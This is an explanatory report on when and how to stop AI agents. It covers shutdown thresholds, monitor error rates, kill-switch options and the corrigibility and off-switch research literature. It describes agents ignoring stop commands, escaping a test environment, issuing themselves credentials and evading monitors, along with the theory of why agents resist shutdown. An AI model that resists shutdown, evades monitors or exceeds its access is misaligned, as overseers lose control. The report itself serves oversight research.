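| Flag and an independent second sign | 15, then 20 | 23% | Yes | Yes |
| Flag and an overlapping second sign | 15, then 2 | 2.9% | Yes | No |

The last row shows what happens when one innocent cause can produce both signs. A migration copies a database, which sets off the monitor, and often uses a newly opened account. New accounts might appear in 60% of bad cases and only 3% of all harmless ones, which gives the ratio of 20. But many of the harmless cases that the monitor has *already flagged* are migrations, so perhaps 30% of harmless flagged cases involve a new account, and the relevant ratio is 2. To justify a shutdown, the second sign would have to be about seven times as likely in bad flagged cases as in harmless flagged ones.

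Two monitors that read the same material overlap in this way. Raghav paired the probe with a second detector that read the conversation as text, and halted a run only when both flagged it. When at most one in 20 harmless runs was halted, the best pair caught 9 of 38 leaking runs, while the probe alone caught 10. Raghav therefore recommends sending flags to a reviewer who has different information. At the retailer, that information is the cloud host's ownership records.

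Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely during a run. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per check becomes 40% over ten independent checks. Raghav's harmless runs had a median of 23 checks each, and 59% of them set off at least one flag. Seeing at least one flag therefore multiplies the odds that a run is bad by at most 1.7, even if every bad run sets one off. A stricter setting, which flagged about 5% of harmless runs, caught only 26% of the leaking ones. Before using an error rate, the engineer should check whether it applies to a single action or to a whole night's work.

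### When to wait

The formula assumes that the engineer must decide on the evidence at hand. Doctors can often order a test first, so a later version of their model has two thresholds. As *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* explains, the doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, treats above the upper one, and investigates further in between.

An AI agent may do more harm while people investigate. At 02:10 the copy has about 50 minutes left to run. If the $5 million loss builds up evenly, a real threat costs $100,000 for each minute of delay. Suppose the cloud host will confirm in ten minutes whether the company owns the account. If the threat has a 23% chance of being real, waiting has an expected cost of 0.23 × $1 million, or $230,000. Shutting the agent down now has an expected cost of 0.77 × $500,000, or $385,000, because the shutdown might be needless.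 Waiting is cheaper, and would be for any delay up to about 17 minutes.

The same calculation favours immediate isolation. The expected cost of isolating needlessly is 0.77 × $50,000, or $38,500, which is less than the cost of waiting two minutes. Isolation also stops the copy, so the engineer can wait for the host's answer at little further risk before deciding on a shutdown.

With only the flag as evidence, however, the probability is 1.5%, and waiting ten minutes would cost about $15,000 on average, compared with about $49,000 for immediate isolation. The engineer should wait, even though the probability is above the 1% threshold, provided the host's reply is coming. The case for waiting is much weaker if nobody knows when the host will reply or if the most sensitive records are first in the queue. Waiting also has no value if the reply could not change the decision.

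Reversible steps should require less evidence because mistakes do less harm and because these steps allow time to gather better evidence. *ADAPTD* (Kim, Zhu and Dán, 2026) applies this principle to a simulated defence against malware that spreads through a company's network. Its model assigns penalties for a compromised part of the network, each firewall change, lost connections and a false *eviction*, which means reinstalling every computer when nothing was wrong. The model blocks traffic when the expected reduction in penalties exceeds the penalty for blocking, and restores the connection if later evidence makes an attack less likely. It evicts only when the expected penalty for continued blocking exceeds the penalty for a false eviction.

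In the simulations with an attack, combining blocking with eviction cost about 546 units, compared with 596 for eviction alone. When there was no attack, the system still evicted wrongly in 5.5% of runs. In the model, a reversible step can also become expensive. An hour without the agent may cost the retailer little, but a week may cost more than a shutdown, so the engineer should set a time to review the isolation.

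Acting on every alert can do more harm than the attack itself. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) ran two-hour attacks on a network of 37 virtual machines. Defenders could isolate a machine or switch it off, and a needless isolation carried half the penalty of a needless shutdown. One automated defender responded to every alert it could. With simulated staff at work on the network, its total penalty was 12,157 against an attacker that explored widely, compared with 10,875 for doing nothing. The gap was much larger against an attacker that headed straight for its target, with a penalty of 9,525 for the automated defender and 2,883 for doing nothing.

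Five people with experience of reading logs did far better, with average costs of 2,875 against the first attacker and 2,956 against the second. They avoided most false alarms, though doing nothing against the second attacker would still have had a slightly lower cost. Five people are too few for a firm comparison, and the test deliberately assigned a high cost to lost availability. But the test shows that a defender can catch most of an attack and still do harm by stopping too much.

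### Where the calculation can mislead

Nobody knows how often AI agents behave dangerously. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can predict unethical actions, uses a rate of 8%. That figure is an estimate of how often *users* make malicious requests, which was the closest substitute available.

The rate also depends on what counts as trouble. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 16,118 episodes of misalignment in 20,574 real coding sessions by looking for places where the developer objected. Trouble is routine by that definition, but 90.5% of the episodes took extra effort and reduced trust rather than causing irreversible damage. The method misses anything the developer did not notice or fixed without comment. The engineer needs the rate of the event that would cost $5 million, which is surely far lower.

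An engineer who doesn't know how often cases are bad can work backwards from the thresholds for acting. If a flag multiplies the odds by 15, isolation is justified when more than about one case in 1,500 is bad, and shutdown when more than about one in 150 is. The engineer may still be confident that the true rate lies between those two figures, which would justify isolation but not shutdown. If the rate could plausibly be above or below one of the figures, the calculation can't settle that decision, and the engineer should say so in the written rationale.

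A possible catastrophe can justify a shutdown even when it is very unlikely. Suppose a writer argues that the agent might cause $50 billion of damage. A $500,000 shutdown is then justified if the probability of that damage exceeds one in 100,000. If one case in 1,000 were that dangerous, the company should stop the agent without waiting for a flag, and should never have started it. That may be right for some systems, but more often the writer has combined the loss from the worst outcome with the probability of any trouble, and most misbehaving agents would not cause a catastrophe. A shutdown can also do extreme harm, for example if a hospital depends on the system.

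Breaking a large risk into steps makes such estimates easier to check. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose doing this with *Bayesian networks*, which link events by probabilities that people can update as evidence arrives. They argue that the cyber-risk thresholds AI companies have published rely too much on tests of what a model can do and too little on evidence about real harm. Their worked example concerns phishing, and they are judging when a model's risks become intolerable, not whether to stop an agent in the next ten minutes. To use such a network during an incident, a company would need to have built it beforehand.

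The formula is also fair only if people include the costs to everyone affected. If customers would bear $4 million of the $5 million loss and the retailer counts only its own share, its threshold for a shutdown rises from 9% to 33%. At a probability of 23%, the retailer would leave the agent running when a shutdown would be better overall. A needless stop can also cost outsiders money, such as merchants who cannot sell while the shop is down. A rationale should list each group's losses separately, so that a reader can see whose interests the writer has left out.

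Finally, the error rates may not hold if an attacker or the agent learns how the monitor works. An agent that knows the monitor flags large transfers could copy the database in small pieces. If the detection rate fell from 82% to 20% and false alarms stayed the same, a flag would raise the probability only to about 0.4%, and the absence of a flag would be little reassurance. Abbasi and colleagues found that only one of the eleven evaluations tested attackers who adapt. They assume in their own tests that attackers don't adapt, and Kim and colleagues leave the problem to future work. The published figures are best read as upper limits on how well a monitor will do against a capable adversary.

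### Triggers written beforehand

A company can do much of this reasoning before anything goes wrong and write the result down as a *trigger*, a rule for which observation calls for which stop. One example is the 30-minute default-to-stop rule in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A trigger saves time and lets people debate the downsides of stopping or continuing before anyone has to decide whether to wake the head of security.

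The company has to test the trigger on cases like those it will meet in use. Gao shows that a company needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that a threshold gives at most 5% false alarms. With fewer, even a threshold above every observed score would not give that confidence, because a trigger with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise no alarms on 58 harmless cases slightly more than 5% of the time. Ten attempts at the same task do not count as ten independent cases.

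Even a properly set threshold may fail when conditions change. In one of Gao's experiments, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that a detector relying on old examples of normal work became less accurate when the agent's behaviour changed, and that fresh examples restored its accuracy. A company should therefore retest its triggers whenever it changes the model, the tools or the kind of work.

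Some dangers will not match any trigger. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that a model built for long tasks behaved in unwanted ways that the company's tests had missed. Staff had to recognise the problem without a rule that described it. OpenAI then paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use.

It is probably best to use triggers for stops that are reversible and cause little disruption, and judgement for those that cause a lot. The retailer could decide in advance that if an agent starts sending customer data to an unlisted account, the engineer on call revokes its key unless the account's owner can be confirmed within two minutes. A shutdown would need a written rationale. The engineer should also be free to isolate an agent when no trigger applies, because staff who treat the list of triggers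 as complete will be slow to act on anything new.

Whoever writes a trigger should record the costs and error rates behind it. In the week before Christmas, a needless shutdown might cost the retailer $1 million instead of $500,000, which would raise the threshold from 9% to about 17%. If the original figures are on record, the person deciding can make that correction in a minute instead of having to follow the rule blindly or ignore it.

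## Choosing what to disconnect

Every trigger and every written rationale must specify what to disconnect. For the retailer's coding agent, the operator could disconnect anything from one session to the company's whole cloud account. For a system that has spread further, the options extend to cutting a data centre's electricity supply. A narrower shutdown disrupts less, but it works only if the operator knows where the problem is.

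### Levels, owners and actions

Feldgoise and colleagues classify kill switches by *intervention level*, the part of the technology where the stop takes effect. The levels run from chips and buildings, through software, to the communications that let a system act on other computers. Each level has its own intervention owners and *intervention actions*. These actions may be narrow or broad, so the level doesn't determine how disruptive a stop is. At the network level, an owner can temporarily block one internet address or cut the connections between many addresses. At the infrastructure level, an owner can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre.

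What to disconnect also depends on the kind of incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer can block the criminal's address, account or harness. If an agent has escaped without its developer noticing, stopping it may take several broader switches, whose owners have to coordinate.

Feldgoise and colleagues' questions for matching an incident to a switch are fairly easy to answer in the retailer's case. The incident comes from the agent's session and the key it created at 01:40. Revoking the key and pausing the agent is the least disruptive combination that should stop it. The duty manager can have this done and is reachable by phone. The engineer can verify the result by checking the cloud host's log for further reads of the database.

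The second answer follows a working rule of choosing the least disruptive action that will halt the harm. An operator can break this rule by disconnecting more than necessary or too little to halt the harm.

Colgan and colleagues arrange the stops in order of escalation, on a ladder with six rungs.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, firm running the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
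| 2 | Disconnect from the network voluntarily, or revoke credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
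| 5 | Compel others to cut the network | Internet carriers, exchanges, the building's operator | Many private parties must act, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why authorities might reach the last step. The developer may be unwilling to act, it may be unable to act, the agent may have compromised the developer's credentials and monitoring, or people may not agree in time that they have lost control. A capable system could cause these failures together by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people in charge.

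### One session or one agent

Some stops are narrower than any on the ladder, and the company running the agent usually controls them. One of these, telling the agent to stop, is unreliable. Fortune (2026) reports that Summer Yue, who works at Meta on making AI agents behave as intended, watched an agent delete her emails in bulk. She told it to stop several times, but it carried on until she cut it off herself. TechTarget advises companies to build the stop switch outside the model's reasoning loop, so that it works whether or not the agent cooperates.

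An operator can suspend a single session while the agent's other sessions continue. MuleSoft's agent switch offers a soft stop, which lets work in progress finish, and a hard stop, which does not. A soft stop is less likely to leave orders and payments half-completed, but at the retailer it might let the agent finish copying the customer database.

To stop a whole agent, the operator can block its identity. MuleSoft's product guide, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, describes how an operator reviews a flagged agent and quarantines it, after which a gateway blocks the agent's requests to its model. The operator can reverse a mistaken quarantine in seconds. The company must have already registered the agent and installed the blocking policy on every gateway the agent uses. The quarantine does not block requests that the agent sends to a model by another route.

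Cutting an agent off from its model also may not stop a command it has already started. The program copying the retailer's database may need no further instructions, so it could finish the copy while the agent is in quarantine. The engineer has to stop the copying program as well as the agent.

TechTarget points out that a switch can also fail if the network carrying its stop command goes down, which leaves the agent running. It suggests making the agent enter a locked or limited mode whenever it loses contact with the switch. However, an ordinary network fault will then interrupt harmless work.

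### Credentials and network access

Whoever issued a credential can normally revoke it. Revoking a single key often takes seconds, though some services keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. Revoking a key stops every program that uses it, which could be one agent or a hundred programs.

Finding every credential is harder. During the July 2026 incident, some agents obtained material that let them issue themselves new administrator credentials, according to OpenAI's technical report. Revoking the existing credentials would not have shut them out. In such a case, responders have to replace whatever the service uses to issue credentials, which also disrupts legitimate users.

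Cutting network access can work even when the operator doesn't know which credentials the agent holds. It is also one of the few ways an affected third party can stop an agent without help. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents' activity inside Hugging Face ended on 13 July, after its security team cut network access. That was four and a half days after the first recorded action, and Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were.

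Hugging Face protected only itself by cutting its network. The agents were still running on OpenAI's computers, and on 19 July they gained much wider access to OpenAI's research systems.

Blocking one address may achieve little against an agent with several routes out. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a control channel that moved automatically between public services. It is more reliable to block all outgoing traffic and then allow only the connections that people can justify. OpenAI blocked all outgoing traffic from its research workloads on 20 July. Such a block also interrupts every legitimate job that needs the internet, so it is easier to impose on a test environment than on a shop.

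### A model everywhere

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can stop answering requests for it. This halts every agent that depends on those servers, without anyone having to find the agent's harness, but it also cuts off every other customer. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that a broad shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world, and advises organisations to plan for one. The US order of June 2026 showed how easily a stop at this level can spread, because Anthropic could not separate the foreign users the order covered from everyone else.

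Stopping a model everywhere can be slow even for a developer with full control. On 19 July, OpenAI received the alert that led to its response. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models and locked down the weights. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more *checkpoint* (a saved version of a model) that had been receiving little traffic. These were unreleased models on the company's own systems. A developer that had licensed copies to other firms would also have had to persuade those firms to act.

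### Data centres and their electricity

A data centre's operator can cut the power or network connection to particular servers, or shut down the whole site. Cutting off one customer's servers takes minutes if the staff know which ones to disconnect and are willing to. Shutting down the site affects every customer, possibly including a hospital that keeps its records there.

Several proposals would allow narrower cuts. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists kill switches in chips, limits on the connections between chips, and ways to classify what a data centre is computing from outside measurements. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid operating licence. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass it. Countries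 would also have to coordinate so that all the most advanced chips had it.

Before anyone can stop an AI system at a data centre, they have to find the right data centre. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it could not say which model was behind it. OpenAI connected its own agents to the incident on 20 July, partly because both companies had found the same stolen credentials. Until then, Hugging Face could not have told a utility which building to disconnect.

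Cutting the grid connection may not stop the computers either, because operators design data centres to survive a power failure. On 22 July 2026, a fault on a transmission line in Virginia caused data centres to move about 3,800 megawatts of demand to backup power, the largest such event that the grid operator PJM had experienced (Wharton, 2026, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*). Power Magazine reports that after a similar fault in 2024, about 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours. The equipment in those data centres typically keeps a site on backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. The US Energy Department has also asked East Coast data centres to use their backup generators during a heatwave, to free up grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). To stop a system by cutting its electricity,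 responders would therefore have to disable the generators and batteries too, or wait for them to run out.

A sudden cut also affects the grid, which must balance supply and demand. PJM explains that in the 2026 event, the loss of the first data centres disturbed the voltage enough to make a second group disconnect. NERC's *Incident Review* records that in 2024 the grid's frequency took about four minutes to settle, and operators had to switch off equipment to bring the voltage down. The grid kept running both times. A planned disconnection of one site should be easier to manage, but a utility would want to do it in stages, and an emergency might not allow that.

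US law offers no quick way to order a power cut. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) notes that obtaining a court order could give the agent time to copy itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues therefore see cutting power as a weak backstop, most useful against a moderately dangerous system that runs on known hardware and that no developer can shut down. They exclude agents that can re-establish themselves faster than people can detect them and issue an order. Backup power narrows the useful cases further, because an agent too slow to move before the order is issued may still be able to do so while the generators run.

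### Copies and open weights

An agent can copy its harness, its model's weights or both. A harness is usually a small program that can run on an ordinary computer, whereas the weights of a capable model are large and need powerful chips. If the agent copies only its harness and keeps using the developer's servers, the developer can still stop it by refusing its requests. If it copies the weights to somebody else's hardware, the developer can no longer stop it this way. Colgan and colleagues write that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device, which is more plausible for a harness than for a large model.

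The weights of an *open-weight* model are public, so copies exist outside the developer's control from the start. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the file and run it without an account, so the developer cannot suspend the user and has no record of what the model is doing. Taking the file off a website prevents new downloads there but does not delete existing copies. A modified copy may also lack safeguards that the developer trained into the original.

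When responding to an attack, Hugging Face first tried to analyse it with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers. No provider could refuse the work, and the analysis did not send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. An attacker could also run the model on its own servers, and the model's developer could not stop this.

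A company that runs an open-weight agent on its own servers can stop it easily, because it controls the harness, the weights and the machines. Stopping a copy that belongs to someone else is harder. Defenders can revoke the credentials it uses, block it from the systems it is attacking, or ask its host to disconnect it if they can find the host. Each measure deals with only one copy or protects only one target. Licensed chips could in principle stop any model running on them, but not one running on older hardware.

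### Options against a system that has spread worldwide

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options the United States could try alone and at short notice if an AI system had spread around the world and threatened human survival or the continuity of government. It finds severe limits to each.

The first option is to use AI tools against the system. One kind, "digital vermin", would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue system needs. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would find the system and remove it. Either tool would need advanced hacking abilities, and the hunter would also have to stay under human control. Vermeer suspects that this control may make it harder for the hunter to defeat a less constrained opponent. The hunter might still have an advantage, because its makers could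 give it whole data centres while the rogue system would have to use whatever computing power it could find. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but they remain highly speculative and could get out of control.

Shutting down the internet would aim to stop the system from spreading and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- *Withdrawing routes.* Networks tell each other which addresses they can reach. If all the largest carriers withdrew these announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But many of the carriers are outside the United States, and a capable system might set up routes of its own.
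- *Disabling the directory.* The domain name system translates names such as a company's web address into numerical ones. Twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Stored copies of the directory would keep most lookups working for about a day, however, and an AI system could simply use the numbers.
- *Disconnecting the hardware.* More than 1,500 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables carry traffic between networks. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private links would still carry some of it.

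Even a successful shutdown would only contain the system. People would then have to remove it from every infected computer without using the internet to coordinate, while financial systems, public safety services and industrial controls were failing.

The third option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which a nuclear warhead produces when it explodes in space. The pulse induces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. Its effect on data centres is very uncertain, since a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside about tenfold. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, with gaps between them for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. The pulse might also do more harm to people than to the AI system, by destroying the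 power grid and the computers people need to fight the system. Vermeer notes that if the authorities knew which data centres to target, they could cut the power to them instead.

For the extreme case, Vermeer concludes that governments need to coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention matters most because no reliable remedy exists. Vermeer told Hall that local interventions could be enough for the incidents seen so far.

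### The least disruptive stop that works

OpenAI's July incident shows how a limited shutdown can fail. On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity, which responders traced to a test of the models' hacking abilities. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after a second alert, responders found that agents had compromised an internal service that supplied them with software. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found. Testing resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through a different flaw in the same software, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

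The stop on 5 July dealt with the service but left the agents free to try again. A longer pause in testing would have been broader, but it would have affected an internal research programme and no customers. Such a pause was probably the least disruptive action that would have halted the harm. This is easier to see in hindsight, because OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know on 5 July how the agents were communicating or why it mattered. OpenAI also accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

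A narrow stop is still often the right first step. In the retailer's case, each minute of copying costs $100,000 if the threat is real. If the engineer needed ten minutes to discover that isolation had failed, a failure would cost $1 million. With a 23% chance that the threat is real and a 20% chance that isolation fails, trying isolation first has an expected cost of 0.23 × 0.2 × $1 million, or $46,000. Going straight to a shutdown would cost an extra $450,000. But if the threat were certain and isolation had a 60% chance of failing, the expected cost of trying it first would be $600,000, and the engineer should choose the shutdown.

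A stop can also break the rule by being too broad. In Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical case, the agent has broken into hospitals and utilities from leased space in a shared data centre. Cutting the building's power would stop the copy there, but it would also shut down the other tenants' systems. If one of those tenants ran a hospital's records system, doctors could lose access to prescriptions and test results. The data-centre operator could instead disconnect only the firm's servers, while each victim revoked the credentials the agent had used.

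Those smaller cuts would have to happen at about the same time. If the hospitals acted first, the agent might have time to use credentials that nobody had found. If only the operator acted, a copy elsewhere could keep using the old credentials. Making several small cuts at once may be less disruptive than making one broad cut, provided someone can reach all the owners. If nobody can, and patients are in immediate danger, closing the building may be the least disruptive action that will work.

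## Judging in theory whether a system will accept being switched off

Revoking a key or disconnecting a server is much easier if the AI system does nothing to prevent it. A system that anticipates being stopped could copy itself, falsify its logs or persuade the operator to wait. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to work out when a system would have reason to do this, and how to design one that would not. Their results concern simplified mathematical agents, so an operator cannot use them to predict what a particular coding agent will do. But the results do show what an operator assumes when relying on the agent's cooperation.

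In this literature, an agent "prefers" one outcome to another if it reliably chooses actions that lead to the first. The word does not imply that the agent has feelings.

### Why a goal can conflict with a shutdown

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the basic argument: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee will fail if somebody switches it off on the way. If the robot can predict this and can disable its off switch, doing so helps it to fetch the coffee. The robot needs no fear of death or built-in urge to survive. Similarly, if the retailer's coding agent aimed only to complete the migration, a pause at 02:12 would be an obstacle, like a full disk.

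The argument seems to apply to almost any goal that takes time to achieve. Turner and colleagues gave it a mathematical form, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains with a small example. An agent can enter one of two rooms, each of which leads to further states, or shut down permanently. Shutting down closes off options, and for most of the goals the agent might have, the best option is in one of the rooms.

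Real systems, however, get their goals through training rather than at random. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, considers an agent that has learned some goal consistent with its training and then meets a new situation. For each goal that favours shutdown there, another fits the training equally well but favours staying on, provided the agent cares enough about the future. This second goal is produced by swapping the value of shutdown with the value of a state that the agent can keep revisiting. With three such states, at most a quarter of the possible goals favour shutdown.

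This conclusion requires every goal that fits the training to be equally likely, which Thorstad (2026) considers implausible in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Someone who has learned not to steal will probably leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one. AI models also apply what they have learned to new cases, so a model that has learned to comply with stop requests may comply with an unfamiliar one. Krakovna and Kramar's result is more worrying for systems trained on few stop requests, and Thorstad agrees that including more in training could improve safety.

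### Corrigibility and utility indifference

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They set four conditions:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports them.
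- It preserves people's ability to correct it, even as it changes itself or creates other systems.

Soares and colleagues would rather remove an agent's reason to resist shutdown than take the obvious approach of penalising deception and tampering. They argue that an agent with a reason to resist would look for methods that the penalty's definition does not cover. They compare such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

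"Corrigibility" describes a simple case in which an agent acts, its programmers may press a shutdown button, and the agent acts again. The agent earns a task score if nobody presses the button, and a shutdown score if somebody presses it and the agent shuts down. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from its task. If shutting down earns only 2, the agent gains by preventing the press. If shutting down earns 20, it gains by causing the press, perhaps by doing something alarming.

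*Utility indifference*, a technique developed by Stuart Armstrong, keeps the two cases equal. If somebody presses the button, the agent receives its shutdown score plus a correction:

correction = expected task score if unpressed − expected shutdown score if pressed

If the task is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 2, a correction of 8 is added when the button is pressed, so the agent expects 10 whether or not that happens. It will therefore not give up any part of its task to change the chance of a press. After a press, it can no longer affect the correction, so it shuts down to get the shutdown score.

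The strongest objection is that an agent can be indifferent to the button and still be unsafe. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software for construction machinery. Making the machines obey the shutdown button would take slightly longer. The agent skips this work because the correction makes up for any shutdown score it loses when the machines keep running. In the retailer's case, such an agent might stop on request but leave behind a copying program that keeps running.

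The correction can also give the agent a reason to press its own shutdown button. Suppose the task will earn 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that only watches expects 5 points. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected task score in the unpressed case becomes 10. The correction then raises the pressed case to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't make heads more likely. A more capable agent might do damage to get itself shut down whenever its work went badly.

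A later version, *causal indifference*, answers part of the objection. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) explains that the agent plans both for a world in which somebody presses the button and for one in which nobody does, and ignores its own influence on which comes about. It then has reason to prepare for a shutdown and to avoid creating programs that would not obey, but it still has no reason to keep people properly informed, so they may not know when to press the button.

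Conitzer discusses the more unusual approach of making shutdown the system's main goal and useful work its second choice. The system runs inside a deliberately weak barrier with an off switch just outside. It does the work as long as it cannot get out, but if it becomes capable enough to escape, it reaches the switch and turns itself off. The main danger is that it might find a destructive way to get shut down, or first create other systems to make sure it stays off. Conitzer would make the switch by far the quickest and easiest way to shut down, and would use the idea only in addition to other safeguards. Designers could still misjudge which abilities are dangerous and make the barrier too strong.

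### Learning from interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error may come to avoid interruptions even if nobody gave it a reason to resist. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a worker shuts the robot down and brings it in, so the robot earns nothing. Working outside therefore earns about 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The same process could teach an agent to disable a stop button.

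Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if interruptions do not affect what it eventually learns to do when left alone. Some learning methods, such as Q-learning, already have this property. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will make the best available choice next, so forcing the agent to stop does not lower the estimate. Another method, Sarsa, uses whatever the agent actually does next, so interruptions do lower its estimates. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its calculation replaces the forced choice with one that the agent would have made itself. Orseau and Armstrong also prove that an idealised agent, able to learn in any environment that follows fixed, computable rules, can be safely interruptible, so great ability does not necessarily lead an agent to resist interruption.

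However, the proofs require the agent to keep exploring, so the button must sometimes fail at first, at a rate that shrinks towards zero. This may be acceptable for a robot in a laboratory but not for an emergency stop. The results also cover only interruptions that designers build into the agent, not someone cutting the power from outside. Orseau and Armstrong do not know whether all learning methods can easily be made safe. Their example is policy search, a family that includes the reinforcement learning methods commonly used to train language models.

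A safely interruptible agent also acts as though nobody will interrupt it again, so it has no reason to leave its work in good order. Orseau and Armstrong accept that planned interruptions, such as an hour's pause every night at 2 a.m., may need a completely different solution.

### The off-switch game

Indifference removes a system's reason to resist. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead looks for a reason a system would want people to be able to stop it. In the game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can switch itself off, propose an action and let the human decide, or act immediately, bypassing the off switch.

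Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 90% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 10% chance of being worth −20. The human knows which it is.

| Robot's choice | Result if the action is good | Result if the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | +10 | −20 | 7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | +10 | 0 | 9 |
| Defer to a human who errs 30% of the time | +7 | −6 | 5.7 |

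Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a faultless human, because such a human lets good actions go ahead and blocks bad ones. They also prove that the robot gains by deferring whenever it thinks the action could turn out good or bad.

If the human errs 30% of the time, the robot does better to bypass the switch. For an error rate *e*, deferring is worth

9 × (1 − *e*) − 2 × *e* = 9 − 11*e*

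which is more than 7 only if *e* is below 2/11, or about 18%.

The game also suggests that written reasons can strengthen the robot's incentive to defer if they make human decisions more accurate. This is an inference from the numbers above, not a result that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report. If a good rationale cuts the human's error rate from 30% to 10%, deferring is worth 7.9 and the robot again has a reason to defer. The effect depends on the robot's estimate of human accuracy, so an improvement it does not know about would not affect that incentive.

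The two kinds of error also have different effects. In this example, a human who blocked no bad actions would still leave the robot as well off as if it had acted immediately. But a human who blocked every bad action and more than 22% of the good ones would remove the robot's incentive to defer. If the human simply followed a monitor with the same error rates as Raghav's probe, deferring would be worth about 8.1, still more than acting immediately.

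Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of human error, in which people rarely make mistakes when the stakes are high. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its incentive to defer is

*σ*² × *R* − |*μ*| × *K*

Here *R* measures how much more readily the human permits better actions, and *K* is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to defer if the human's choices reflect the action's value. A robot that is certain what is best has no reason to defer to somebody who might be wrong. Sometimes that is desirable, since a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But a wrongly confident system could also refuse to defer to a competent operator.

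Designers cannot solve this simply by making the system very uncertain, because it would then be much less useful and might still disable its off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, a robot must be uncertain to keep its off switch, but uncertainty is only a necessary condition.

A more serious objection is that the robot may have other ways to learn what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it might then disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on both how well calibrated the robot's beliefs are and what other information is available. The robot may also be uncertain about the wrong thing. Soares and colleagues imagine a system that maximises people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. It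 might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist people's attempts to stop it from drugging them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reply that designers should represent uncertainty accurately, and they propose looking for robots that behave well with many kinds of human. These are directions for research and would not help an operator who has to deal with a system that somebody else trained.

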